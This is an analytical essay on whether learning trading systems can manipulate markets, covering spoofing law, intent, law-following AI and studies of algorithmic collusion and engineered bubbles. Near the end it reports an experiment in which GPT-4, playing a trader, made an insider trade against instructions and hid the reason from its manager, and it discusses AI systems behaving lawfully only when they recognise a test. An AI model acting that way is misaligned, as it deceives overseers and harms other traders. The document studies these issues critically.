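There is also reason to doubt that the law works like a list of prices. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter defined a price as money someone must pay to do what is permitted, and a sanction as a penalty the law imposes for doing what is forbidden. A driver who pays a parking meter is buying permission to park, whereas paying a fine for blocking a fire hydrant doesn't make blocking it permissible. Similarly, JPMorgan's $920 million payment did not make its eight years of spoofing permissible. Holmes's bad man doesn't care about the difference between a price and a sanction, so he misses part of what the law requires.

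The difference also affects behaviour. Cooter pointed out that a sanction makes the cost jump at the line between legal and illegal conduct. If the jump is large, people stay on the legal side even when officials have set the sanction somewhat too high or too low. Small changes in a price, however, alter what people do. A firm that treats fines as prices obeys only if the expected fine exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. If the fine is $21 million and the chance of being caught is 5 per cent, the expected cost is $1.05 million. The firm will refrain from manipulation that earns $1 million, but will start when a busier market raises the gain to $1.1 million, whereas a firm that accepts the prohibition will refrain in both cases.

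A defender can answer that the law has to work on people who don't accept it, which is why Holmes described it from a bad man's point of view. Legislators can also use sanctions that are hard to treat as a business expense. Under US law, spoofing in futures markets carries up to ten years in prison per count, and regulators can ban people from trading. These threats work well on someone like Coscia, who described the scheme to his programmer. They work less well when a learned policy spoofs without anyone intending it, since there may be no one to convict.

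### Systems that refuse to break the law

A recent proposal keeps the legal test but rejects the bad man. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even ones that would benefit the people the agents work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the idea comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. It assumes that human agents keep their own duty to obey the law, so that employers can't profit by having someone else do the harm. An employee whose manager tells her to spoof is supposed to refuse. Replacing her with software that does whatever it is told removes this safeguard.

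Suppose a spoof is expected to earn $8, the fine is $100 and the chance of being caught is 5 per cent. A system that treats the fine as a cost of trading will spoof, because the expected fine is only $5. A law-following system will not spoof, whatever the profit, the fine or the chance of being caught, because it treats the law as a constraint rather than a cost. It does not need to understand why spoofing is wrong.

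Casey's argument suggests that firms won't build such systems voluntarily, since refusing costs them money. The law would have to require these systems, and someone would have to enforce it. But this may be easier than catching each spoof, because a regulator could run the replay with an imaginary seller before a system traded. The test would have to be hard to recognise, or a system might behave lawfully only during the test.

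A law-following system also needs to know what the law is. A language-model agent can read an exchange's rulebook, although it may misread it. A policy whose only inputs are prices and order sizes cannot, so its developers would have to translate each rule into quantities the policy can measure. The rule against spoofing is especially difficult to translate because it depends on intent, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that the concept of intent cannot be straightforwardly applied to AI systems. A system that refused every order of doubtful legality would also refuse the pension fund's honest bids.

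*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) says it would be reckless just to wait for a solution to such problems, and naive to assume the legal order will adapt by itself.

### Harm that breaks no rule

A trading system can follow the law perfectly and still do harm. The US Congress did not ban spoofing in futures markets by name until 2010. Before then, spoofing cost other traders just as much, but it was less certain that the existing, broader rules against manipulation covered every spoof.

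AI may create more of these gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* argues that some actions that are harmless when people take them become damaging when machines take them at superhuman speed or scale. It suggests that many sophisticated agents could learn to get around the rules against market manipulation. Competing systems might also learn to keep prices high without any agreement between them, and competition law generally does not prohibit this.

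Casey would tell people who object to such harm to get the law changed. Goodpaster thinks this expects too much of the law, which is slow, mostly reacts to harm that has already happened, and often encourages people to obey its letter rather than its spirit. The delay matters a great deal in trading, because a firm can retrain a policy overnight while a new statute may take years.

Legislators can shorten the delay by banning manipulation in general terms, so that the ban covers methods nobody has invented yet. But the broader the rule, the harder it is for a firm to predict what it will have to pay for, or for a law-following system to identify which orders to refuse.

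Casey's remedy also depends on moral judgement. He expects citizens to change the law when they find a machine's decisions unethical, so they must be able to recognise a wrong before the law forbids it. The outline of Goodpaster and Matthews's article includes the question of what a manager should do if it were legal and highly profitable to paint toys with something likely to give children lead poisoning. Someone who took the law as the only test would have no objection to the paint and no reason to want it banned.

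## Whether manipulation requires an intention, and whether an optimiser can have one

When the US Congress banned spoofing by name in 2010, its members presumably thought it was already wrong. Why it is wrong matters a great deal for learning systems. If spoofing is wrong because the spoofer intends to deceive people, a learned trading policy that had no intentions may not have manipulated the market at all, however closely its orders resembled a spoofer's. But if the wrong lies in the effect on the market, it is irrelevant whether the policy intended anything.

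### Deceiving traders or damaging the market

The obvious answer is deception, which philosophers usually define as intentionally causing someone to believe something false. The spoof in the opening example made other traders believe that somebody wanted 5,000 shares when nobody did, and a person who planned it would have deceived them.

Economists tend to look at effects. In a 2008 paper on how to define illegal price manipulation, Albert Kyle and S. Viswanathan argue that a strategy should count as illegal manipulation only if it makes prices less accurate and markets less liquid. Accurate prices direct money to the companies that can use it best. Liquid markets, in which people can trade without moving the price much, let them pass on risks cheaply. The spoof seems to do both kinds of damage. It raised the price by about ten cents although nothing had changed at the company, and traders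 who have fallen for a spoof tend to protect themselves afterwards by offering fewer shares or worse prices. But Kyle and Viswanathan's definition also requires that the trader intend to pursue a scheme that has these effects.

The philosopher Joseph Heath thinks that competing for profit is morally acceptable only because competition usually leaves society better off. He concludes that firms should not profit from market failures, where competition stops having that result, such as when one side of a trade knows something important that the other side can't find out. On this view, a spoofer is like a factory that saves money by polluting a river, because the spoofer profits from a flaw in the market rather than from supplying something that someone wanted.

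### Is a spoof just a bluff?

An argument from effects can also favour the spoofer. Cooper, Davis and Van Vliet (2016), in *The Mysterious Ethics of High-Frequency Trading*, conclude that even intentional deception is not in itself misconduct in a financial market. They compare trading to poker, where bluffing is fair but using a marked deck that only one player can read is not, because the other players would refuse to play if they knew. They think a spoof is a bluff, because the order is real and anyone fast enough can trade with it. The spoofer is gambling that nobody will. Their example of a marked deck is the dark pool, a private venue where most traders cannot see the orders.

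Cooper and colleagues also argue that all deception between algorithms is "interpretive". An order is only data, and an algorithm goes wrong when it draws a false conclusion from too little data. This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose algorithm A posts an order because a share is briefly cheaper on another exchange, and algorithm B sends an order to trade with it. Before B's order arrives, the price difference disappears and A cancels. A's owner did nothing wrong. B acted on a false conclusion because its designers chose to have it react quickly and accepted that it would make some mistakes.

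If regulators leave spoofers alone, Cooper and colleagues expect firms to replace the algorithms that fall for spoofs with better ones, making the whole market more robust. They admit that one could defend burglary in the same way, since it encourages people to buy better locks. They reply that high-frequency traders, unlike burglars, do something useful, because their constant quoting makes it cheaper for everyone else to trade. This reply is weak because only the honest quoting is useful, and it doesn't justify the spoofing, just as a locksmith's work during the day wouldn't justify burgling houses at night.

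A better argument comes from iceberging, in which a buyer splits a large order into small pieces to hide how much it wants. Iceberging makes prices less accurate by hiding real demand, yet nobody calls it misconduct. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, even requires brokers to seek the best execution they reasonably can, which often means iceberging. So deception as such can't be what regulators object to. One answer is that hiding real demand is different from displaying false demand. People accept the first in ordinary bargaining. A house buyer needn't reveal how much she would pay, but she shouldn't invent a rival bidder.

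*Why Spoofing Should Not Be Deregulated and Permitted in Financial Markets* (Krawczyk, 2025) replies to Cooper and colleagues and to Kasim Khorasanee, another philosopher who has defended spoofing. Krawczyk accepts that spoof orders are real, but says that people can deceive with true statements or with no statement at all. The spoofer chooses the size, side and timing of the orders to make a false conclusion as likely as possible. This is no less deceptive just because the victim had to interpret the orders.

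Krawczyk takes the point about wordless deception from Kant's lectures, but Kant's example is less helpful than it looks. Kant described someone who packs his bags so that onlookers will think he is leaving, and did not consider this a lie because the onlookers had no right to expect his packing to reveal his plans. The dispute about spoofing therefore depends partly on whether traders have a right to expect genuine orders. Cooper and colleagues mention in a footnote that in the old trading pits, someone who tried to withdraw an offer had to stand by it or leave the exchange. That is evidence of such an expectation, which poker players have never had, and the ban on spoofing has since made it official. Similarly, the argument that traders consent to the risk of deception by entering the market shows at most that spoofing would be fair if the rules allowed it.

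Khorasanee is mainly concerned with companies that use futures to protect themselves against price changes. These companies need to place large orders, which fast traders often detect and buy ahead of, raising the price. If spoofing were legal, the order book would be harder to read and the companies would be safer. Krawczyk tests this argument against the philosopher Thomas Carson's principle of self-defence, which allows deception if it is needed to prevent harm from someone else's wrongdoing. Spoofing does not seem necessary, because a company can disguise its order by splitting it into pieces of random size and sending them at random intervals. The fast traders' conduct is not obviously wrong either, since they are only making predictions from data that anyone can buy.

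Spoofing can also hurt people who are not speculators and never look at the order book. Krawczyk imagines an investor who compares three shares with dividend yields of 5, 4.85 and 4.75 per cent, and decides to buy the first. The next morning a spoofer pushes its price up by 5 per cent, which cuts its yield to about 4.76 per cent, so she buys the second share instead. By evening the first share is back at its old price. She has lost 0.15 percentage points of yield, or $15 a year on $10,000. But the honest pension fund could have cost her the same $15, so Krawczyk's argument still depends on the deception.

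### When nobody meant to deceive

If a learned policy placed the same orders, the investor and the buyers would lose as much as before. The accounts differ on what else would stay the same.

Krawczyk's argument is weaker here, because it relies on the spoofer choosing orders to mislead. Nobody chose the policy's bids for that reason, but training selected them because misled traders paid more. Biologists say that some orchids deceive bees, without supposing that orchids have plans. The policy deceived traders in at least this sense, but this sense of deception doesn't imply blame. A defender of the deception account could still accuse the firm of carelessness, but probably not of deceit.

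The verdict changes less on Heath's account, because the firm is still making money from a market failure and has a reason to stop as soon as it finds out where the money comes from. Under Kyle and Viswanathan's definition, the same damage does not count as illegal manipulation because nobody intended it.

Cooper and colleagues don't think intention should matter, so for them it makes no difference whether an optimiser can have one. They propose three conditions for any trading strategy, whoever or whatever devised it. The strategy should be prudent, meaning that the firm monitors it, limits its losses and knows that it can cover its costs. It should not stop other traders from adding their own information to the price, which rules out flooding an exchange with messages to slow it down. And it should not get around open pricing by using dark pools or hidden orders. However, a learned policy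 could still spoof while meeting all three conditions.

### What the law requires

US law makes intention part of the definition of spoofing. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures markets, a trader spoofs by placing an order while intending to cancel it before it trades. In 2013 guidance, the CFTC took the position that reckless trading is not spoofing. Unlike the spoofing ban, a neighbouring ban on disrupting a market's closing period explicitly covers reckless conduct. But the CFTC's general rule against manipulation and fraud, Rule 180.1, covers recklessness, so the CFTC may still have a case if it can't show an intent to cancel.

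No US statute bans spoofing in shares by name, so the SEC relies on general bans on fraud and manipulation. Most of these require scienter, a guilty state of mind, which the Supreme Court described in 1976 as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Most appeals courts also accept serious recklessness. In *SEC v. Lek Securities* (2017), the SEC accused a broker of giving market access to traders who placed and cancelled orders at several prices on one side of the book. The judge let the case go ahead and remarked that scienter is sometimes all that separates manipulation from legitimate trading. The pension fund's orders, for example, were identical to the spoofer's. If the trader is a policy with no state of mind, there is no scienter to distinguish manipulation from legitimate trading.

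Lawyers rarely have a confession, so they infer intent from the pattern of orders. Bloomberg Law's *spoofing market manipulation cases set stage for more enforcement* lists the usual evidence:

- what percentage of the orders the trader cancelled
- how many of the small orders traded, compared with the large ones
- how long the large orders stayed in the book, compared with other traders' large orders
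- how many orders the trader placed for each trade
- whether someone designed the program to avoid trading the large orders, as Coscia did

A learned policy could match a human spoofer on the first four without anyone having planned it. Cooper and colleagues dislike such evidence even when it is used against people, because an honest firm with a good reason for cancelling so often might have to reveal a valuable strategy to prove it. They suspect that some innocent firms would rather plead guilty and pay.

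The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, focuses more on effects. It covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and its basic definition doesn't mention what the trader intended. A trader can avoid liability by showing that they had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice the regulator has accepted. But a separate directive requires member states to treat serious manipulation as a crime when it is intentional.

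Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, explains to computer scientists how criminal lawyers rank states of mind. Purpose is at the top, followed by knowledge that a result is practically certain, recklessness (being aware of an unreasonable risk and taking it anyway) and negligence. Strict liability, which requires no fault, is at the bottom. The table applies this ranking to a firm whose policy has learned to spoof in futures. Its entries follow the wording of the rules, which courts have had little chance to apply to learned policies.

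| What the firm did | Covered by the US ban on spoofing? | Covered by CFTC Rule 180.1? | Covered by the EU regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained the policy in order to spoof | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saw the policy spoofing and left it running | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Ignored an obvious risk that it would learn to spoof | No | Probably | Yes |
| Never thought about the risk, but should have | No | Probably not | Yes |
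| Took every reasonable precaution | No | No | Apparently |

The drawback of the EU's approach, shown in the last row, is that a firm can break the rule without doing anything wrong, so the word "manipulation" no longer implies that anyone behaved badly.

### Would the system post bids that everyone ignored?

All this assumes that the policy itself has no intentions. Some computer scientists have tried to define intention in a way that does not require a human mind, and by their definitions an optimiser may well have intentions.

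Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed one such definition in 2018. It describes an agent by the actions open to it, the probabilities it assigns to their results and the value it places on each result. To find out whether the agent acted in order to affect something, imagine that this thing would turn out the same way whatever the agent did. The agent intended to affect it if

value of the action ≤ value of the best alternative, with the result guaranteed

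People who carry umbrellas intend to stay dry, because they would leave the umbrella at home if they were certain to stay dry anyway. Carrying an umbrella also tires the arm, but they don't intend that, because they would still carry it if their arm were certain to tire anyway. The full definition has further conditions. For example, the agent must think the intended result possible and like it at least as well as the other results the action could have.

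In the spoofing example, the system has bought 100 shares at 100.02 and must decide whether to post the bids for 5,000. Suppose posting them costs 50 cents on average, because of the tiny chance that someone sells into them. If the price doesn't rise, the system has to sell its shares at 100.00 and loses $2.

| Situation | Result if it posts the bids | Result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Other traders react to the bids | $7.50 | −$2.00 |
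| The price rises to 100.10 whatever the system does | $7.50 | $8.00 |
| Other traders ignore the bids | −$2.50 | −$2.00 |

In the ordinary market the system posts the bids. If the price were going to rise anyway, it wouldn't post them, because that would save 50 cents. So on this definition it posts them in order to raise the price. The last row is a simpler check with the same result, since the system wouldn't post bids that everyone ignored. The pension fund would post its bids in all three situations because it wants the shares, even though it would rather the price didn't rise.

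Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues developed a related definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) and used it to infer the intentions of reinforcement-learning agents and language models from their behaviour. The method suits trading systems because a researcher can change the situation in a simulator and see which orders change.

A frozen policy keeps posting bids that everyone ignores for as long as the order book looks the way it did in training, so this wouldn't show that the bids were innocent. The developers would have to retrain the policy in a market where traders ignore large bids, and the experiment therefore tests the policy together with its training. If the retrained policy stopped posting the bids, the original training must have preserved them because of their effect on other traders.

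Ashton builds his definitions from criminal law because he thinks definitions based on precedent are more likely to protect programmers in court. In law, direct intent requires that the person aimed at the result, though they needn't have wanted it for its own sake. The result needn't have been likely, so an assassin who hits a target from very far away still intended to hit it. People also intend the means they use to reach an end. In an English case from 1960, the court held that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official. This defeats the common defence that trading systems only pursue profit, because moving the price was the means by which the spoof was meant to make a profit.

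Side effects are harder to classify as intended or unintended. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money doesn't aim to kill the passengers, but knows that their deaths are virtually certain. English lawyers call this oblique intent, and it can be enough for murder. Ashton thinks algorithms are more likely to do criminal things as side effects than as aims, because they pursue a single goal without common sense. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds oblique intent to two existing formal accounts, with a definition that can be applied without knowing what the agent values.

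However, the result that matters for oblique intent here is the false impression of demand, rather than the price rise. The pension fund knows that a visible bid for 5,000 shares will almost certainly push up the price, so it obliquely intends the rise. It has done nothing wrong, because unlike the spoofer it creates no false impression of demand.

US law uses a different test, the intent to cancel. This is an example of what Ashton calls ulterior intent, an intention to do something further after the act itself. A good way to check for it is to ask whether the system would have posted its orders if it knew that all of them would trade at once. An honest market maker would, because it would earn the difference between its bid and its offer. The pension fund would too, but the spoofer would not. The earlier replay with an imaginary seller also answers this question. Asking whether the system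 would have posted its bids if it could not cancel them works less well, because neither the spoofer nor the market maker would have.

### An intention without a guilty mind

An agent can pass these tests without having scienter. Poker programs that bluff would pass, because they wouldn't make a large bet on a bad hand if opponents ignored bets, but nobody thinks they have a guilty mind. The tests show what an action was for, but not whether the agent knew that the action was forbidden or would hurt someone. The results in the table would be the same in a market where everyone had agreed to allow spoofing.

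The policy may not represent its effects on other people. Someone who draws a causal model of the market can include a variable for other traders' beliefs and see that the spoof works by changing them, but the policy might have learned only that large bids score well when it holds shares to sell. That usually isn't enough for intention in law, which requires that the person actually foresaw the result, not just that a reasonable person would have.

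Foresight may be easier to prove for an algorithm than for a person if the algorithm makes predictions, because they are on record and anyone with access can inspect them. An English trial judge once told a jury that they couldn't "take the top of a man's head off" to see what he intended. But Ashton points out that many successful reinforcement-learning systems are model-free. They choose actions without explicitly predicting what will happen next, so inspecting one would not reveal a forecast that the price will rise. Even if a system does make forecasts, Ashton worries that it could escape a finding of intent by getting them wrong, for instance by rating a harmful result as very unlikely.

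Whether an optimiser can have an intention depends on why someone is asking. A learned policy can have all the intention an exchange needs to separate spoofs from honest bids, and the exchange can test for it. But the policy lacks most of what makes a bad intention blameworthy. A language-model agent could come closer to having a blameworthy intention, if what it says about other traders' beliefs and the rules really guides its orders.

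### Rules that do without the guilty mind

US enforcement authorities have said they are confident that existing law can deal with AI. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (2025) questions this, particularly for criminal law, where state of mind usually separates innocent conduct from wrongdoing. Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, has similar doubts about securities law. In *Agentic AI And Securities Law*, Hall (2026) argues that scienter was designed for human defendants, and that a culpable state of mind is hard to identify when a system optimising an objective shapes the conduct. In a September article, Hall (2026) recalls that over the summer he had treated a manipulative strategy that no human designed as a hypothetical. He wants Congress to act promptly and, according to Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), prefers this to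 the trial-and-error enforcement that the US tried with cryptocurrency.

The simplest replacement for intent is a numerical limit on conduct, because nobody then has to prove what a firm meant. Cooper and colleagues mention that some exchanges fine firms that send more than, for example, fifty messages per trade. But the spoof in the opening example would easily comply with such a limit. The system sends one order to buy its shares, one to post the large bids, about twenty messages to cancel and repost them as the price rises by ten cents, one order to sell and one final cancellation. That is about 24 messages for two trades. An honest market maker in a volatile market could send far more per trade.

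Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, argues for a "harm-centric" definition of manipulation in the EU. He distinguishes four cases. AI can be the victim of someone else's manipulation, have ordinary unintended consequences, be a tool that people consciously misuse, or commit misconduct of its own. Only conscious misuse involves a guilty mind in the ordinary sense, but a definition based on harm could also cover the system's own misconduct.

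Even without an intent requirement, supervisors would still have to prove causation. In the example, they would have to show that the price rose because of the bids and not because of good news about the company. They need to see the orders to do that, and Azzutti notes that the EU has no common standard for exchanges to send them order-book data continuously, as they do with completed trades. "Harm" would also have to mean something narrower than loss, since honest orders can cost other people money too.

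Azzutti would combine the new definition with several layers of criminal and administrative liability. Some division like this seems right, because the consequences of breaking a rule don't all need the same justification. A firm whose policy has spoofed could have to return the $8 even if nobody was at fault, just as people have to return money that a bank pays them by mistake. A fine should require at least carelessness, and a prison sentence should require something close to purpose or knowledge. A careful firm that shut its policy down at the first suspicious pattern would then have to return its gain, but would not be found at fault.

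The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a US Senate bill of 2023 that lapsed without a vote, would have made anyone who deploys an AI model liable for what the model does, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Under such a rule a court would examine the firm's precautions and would not need to decide whether the system had an intention, so firms would have a reason to test their policies before letting them trade. However, much would depend on what counted as "reasonable", and the buyers would get nothing from a firm that had taken reasonable steps but whose system harmed them anyway.

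Ashton suggests that a system's intentions could matter even if the law never treats the system as guilty. People who help with a crime are normally liable only if someone commits it. A program can't commit a crime, so its owner can't be its accomplice. But courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid finding out a fact as if they knew it. Once there is a reliable test for whether a policy posts bids in order to mislead, a firm that chooses not to run the test will find it much harder to claim it didn't know.

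## What profit-seeking systems do when nobody tells them to manipulate

Arbitrage means profiting from different prices for the same asset. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Michael Wellman*, gives the example of a share that costs $30 in one market and $32 in another. A trading system can buy in the first market, sell in the second and keep the $2. These trades help other people too, because they bring the two prices together. But a system could also make money by causing a price gap that would not otherwise exist.

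The subject of Kumar's profile is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who has written about the ethics of trading agents with Uday Rajan. Wellman (2016), in *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, imagines a system called Arb-Bot and sorts what it might do into four levels:

1. It searches for price gaps that already exist.
2. It widens gaps by moving the market on purpose, for instance by spoofing.
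3. It creates new gaps, for instance by inventing financial instruments.
4. It subverts markets maliciously.

If the owner told Arb-Bot to find price gaps and trade on them, it exceeds its instructions at the second level. But the builders of a learning system usually give it an objective, such as profit, which behaviour at all four levels can serve. A spoof then falls within what the owner asked for, even though the owner didn't have it in mind, unless a constraint forbids it.

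In 2016 Wellman still listed it as an open question whether a system could learn to manipulate a market automatically. His team had reproduced spoofing in a simulated market. He told Kumar that nobody outside the firms knew how much real spoofing was already automated.

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trader that holds two futures contracts in a rising market and tries to grow its portfolio quickly. At each step it can buy or sell either contract, honestly or with a spoof, or do nothing. Sometimes it can't find anyone to trade with, and a spoof can solve this problem. In a simulation based on American share indexes from the spring of 1995, the manipulative strategy did better than trading honestly or holding the contracts. This is not very surprising, since the researchers had included spoofing among the trader's options and built a market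 in which it worked. Their model can show when spoofing is profitable, but not whether a system would discover it. David Byrd later reported that an agent trained to make a profit did discover it in a simulated market.

### Why two speculators earn more by trading less

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji let their systems choose only how much to buy or sell and gave them no manipulative actions.

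The simulated market runs in periods, with a new asset in each. Two speculators know exactly what the asset is worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random, and another group of investors ignores the news and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders but can't tell who placed which. It sets a price that balances the cost of holding stock against the cost of pricing the asset wrongly.

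Suppose that news makes the asset worth $12 more than usual, and that every 1,000 shares the speculators buy raise the price by $1. (These numbers are made up, but the quantities below follow from the paper's formulas.) If each speculator buys 4,000 shares, the price rises by $8, leaving each a profit of $4 a share, or $16,000. If each buys only 3,000, the price rises by $6 and each earns $18,000. The table shows one speculator's profit in all four cases.

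| | The other buys 3,000 | The other buys 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 3,000 | $18,000 | $15,000 |
| Buys 4,000 | $20,000 | $16,000 |

Each speculator earns more by buying 4,000 shares than 3,000, whatever the other does. Two speculators who each maximise this period's profit will therefore make $16,000 each, although they would make $18,000 each if both bought 3,000. Economists call it collusion if the two hold back from competing and buy 3,000 each, and many use the word even if they never agreed to anything. Other traders pay for the extra profit, and the price becomes less accurate because it reflects only $6 of the $12 of news instead of $8.

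The researchers put two copies of a simple reinforcement-learning method, Q-learning, in the place of the speculators. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of how much each possible order will earn, now and later, in each situation. After every period it corrects one entry:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit this period + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

A situation consists of the last asset's price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. At first the system places mostly random orders, but it gradually shifts to the orders with the highest estimates. It has no information about whom it is trading against, and the two copies cannot communicate.

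Dou and colleagues ran each market 1,000 times and continued each run until neither system had changed its strategy for a million periods. They scored profits on a scale from 0 for full competition to 1 for a perfect cartel. When there was little random trading, the average score was about 0.75, and profits were about 10 per cent above the competitive level. In the example, each speculator would earn about $17,500.

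Profits were also high when there was a lot of random trading, or noise. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a talk for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, Goldstein says that collusion appears when noise is low and when it is high, "but not in the middle". The paper's results are less clear-cut, because average profits dipped at moderate levels of noise but stayed above the competitive level throughout.

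### Prices that trigger a punishment

When there was little noise, the systems learned what economists call a price-trigger strategy. Each system limits its trading as long as the last price moved only moderately in response to the news. A larger move suggests that somebody traded too much, and both systems then trade aggressively for a while, which costs them both money. Edward Green and Robert Porter described such a strategy in 1984 as a way for firms to sustain collusion when they can't observe their rivals' actions.

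The systems learned this strategy by trial and error, not by reasoning. Early in training, when most orders are random, large orders earn the most, so both systems come to favour them. Once both place large orders all the time, those orders earn little, and their estimated value slowly falls. Eventually small orders have the higher estimated value after a moderate price move. Both systems then place small orders, the price again moves moderately, and the good results raise the estimate further. After a big price move, large orders are still the best choice because the other system is placing them too, and this works as a punishment even though nobody designed it.

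Dou and colleagues checked this account by interfering with the trained systems. In one experiment, they added an extra random order to the market at a moment when it would hurt the systems. When this order was only 0.25 per cent of the size of a system's usual order, the systems on average did not react. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all set off a similar burst of aggressive trading in the next period and a weaker one in the period after. In another experiment, they forced one system to trade more for a single period. It gained at the other's expense, but in the next period both systems traded aggressively and lost money.

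The most convincing check removed the last price from what the systems could observe. They then failed to learn the punishment, and the extra profit fell to zero. This resembles testing for intention by checking whether a system would still post bids if everyone ignored them. The systems learned to hold back only if they could tell from prices whether the other was holding back too. So in a weak sense, they held back in order to keep the arrangement going.

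### Learning too much from bad luck

When there is a lot of noise, prices reveal too little about the other speculator for punishment to work. The systems still placed orders that were too small, but for a different reason, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity".

Large orders are risky in a noisy market. If the noise traders happen to buy at the same moment, the price shoots up and the system makes a big loss. Its estimate for large orders may then fall so far that it stops placing them, so it never collects the evidence that the loss was bad luck. Good luck distorts the estimate for less time, because the system keeps placing large orders until more typical results bring the estimate back down. Similarly, someone who has a terrible first meal at a restaurant may never go back to find out that the food is usually good.

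In this noisy market, when the researchers forced one system to trade more, the other did not react. Either system could have earned more by placing larger orders, and each profited because the other also kept its orders too small.

In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) complains that Dou and colleagues use variants of the word "collusion" 322 times while denying any agreement, communication or intent. He asks how there can be wrongdoing without intent. His complaint is fair in the noisy case, where each system simply trades too cautiously, and Dou and colleagues accept that a stricter definition of collusion from earlier research might exclude that case. It is less fair in the quiet market, where each system's restraint depended on the other's and a breach was costly to both.

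Someone who judges conduct by its effects will treat the two cases alike, since both make prices less accurate and trading more expensive for everyone else. But the effect is modest. In one quiet market, the two speculators together earned about 108 units in an average period, all from investors who ignored the news. Without collusion they would have earned roughly 98, because they knew something the others did not. The speculators also did not mislead anybody. They only used less of their information than they could have, which traders are normally free to do, so this is collusion but probably not manipulation.

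### Systems that plan a bubble

The same three researchers found behaviour much closer to Wellman's second level when they gave the systems the ability to plan. Basic Q-learning reacts to past results, whereas a planning system also works out how its current orders will affect its later opportunities. The simulated market in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) includes trend followers, who buy because the price has been rising, and some traders who bet against wrong prices but have limited means to do so.

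Suppose that good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $104. The planning systems buy together and push the price past $104. The rise attracts trend followers, who take it to $108. The systems then sell to them, and the price falls back to $104, so a trend follower who bought at the top loses $4 a share. In his slides for the forum, Goldstein (2026) describes this reversal as "crash-like". The systems can do the same in reverse after bad news.

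This is harder to coordinate than holding back. Once the bubble is large, each speculator does better by selling before the others. And if no bubble forms, the speculators have little means of punishing anyone who failed to buy. The planning systems overcame both problems without communicating, by using a more complex set of price triggers. They settled on these strategies when trend following was strong. Goldstein says systems using the basic method behaved differently.

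The researchers made the strategy possible by including trend followers and giving the systems a planning module, but they did not supply it, whereas Martínez-Miranda and colleagues had supplied the spoofing strategy in their study. The case is also awkward for enforcement because every purchase and sale is real, so there are none of the suspicious cancellations that lawyers rely on in spoofing cases. The European definition of manipulation might still apply, since the bubble gives a misleading signal about the price.

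### Language models under pressure

A language-model agent can misbehave without any training on trading profits. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, play a stock trader at a simulated firm that needed better results. The agent had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but when it received an inside tip about a profitable trade, it made the trade and hid the real reason in its report to its manager.

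Here the system acted against a rule it had been given. It also left the tip out of its report, as one would expect from a trader who knew the trade was wrong. The systems in the simulated markets could not conceal anything this way, because they have no way to report. The omission is some evidence of the guilty mind that Q-learning lacks, although the model could also have been imitating stories about dishonest traders. The scenario combined pressure with one tempting trade, so it shows what such an agent can do, not how often one would do it at work. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer models may behave better or worse.

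In more recent work, *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) filled a simulated auction with language-model agents as both buyers and sellers. None had special information that it could secretly exploit with the others. The agents showed a strong disposition effect, a tendency to sell shares that have gained and hold those that have lost. They also expected recent price movements to continue. Together they reproduced several patterns from a well-known 1988 experiment with human traders, in which bubbles were common.

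Ouyang and Sui's study of how agents form expectations suggests another way for a market to go wrong. Agents that expect price rises to continue are much like the trend followers in the planning experiment. If many small investors used such agents, a planning system that created a bubble could have plenty of buyers to sell to. The study doesn't show whether a newer model would act on an inside tip.

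### Does a simulated market tell us about a real one?

Goldstein thinks these experiments are "quite credible" as a guide to real markets. He argues that algorithms are unaware of whether they are in a laboratory, so they don't raise the worry researchers have about human subjects, who may behave differently outside it.

He is right that a Q-learning system can't change its behaviour because it knows researchers are testing it. But the test still has to resemble real conditions, just as the air in a wind tunnel has to flow around a model aeroplane as it would outside. His argument is also weaker for language models, which may find signs in their instructions that they are being tested.

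Several features of the simulated market probably make collusion easier. The main experiments have only two speculators, and both know exactly what the asset is worth. Collusion weakened when the number of speculators rose to nine. Learning also took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. If each period were one second of trading on a US exchange, the fastest runs would take more than three years and the slowest about 8,500.

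Firms could avoid this wait by training their systems in simulators, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do, but the systems would then meet unfamiliar rivals when they began to trade. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) tested this with Q-learning systems that set the prices of goods. The systems learned to collude with the rivals they trained against, but the collusion disappeared outside the training environment and did not return with more practice. Collusion was more durable when the researchers restricted the strategies the systems could learn. This problem mainly affects price triggers, which depend on how a particular rival responds. A system that has learned to avoid large orders because of bad luck might keep avoiding them whichever rivals it met.

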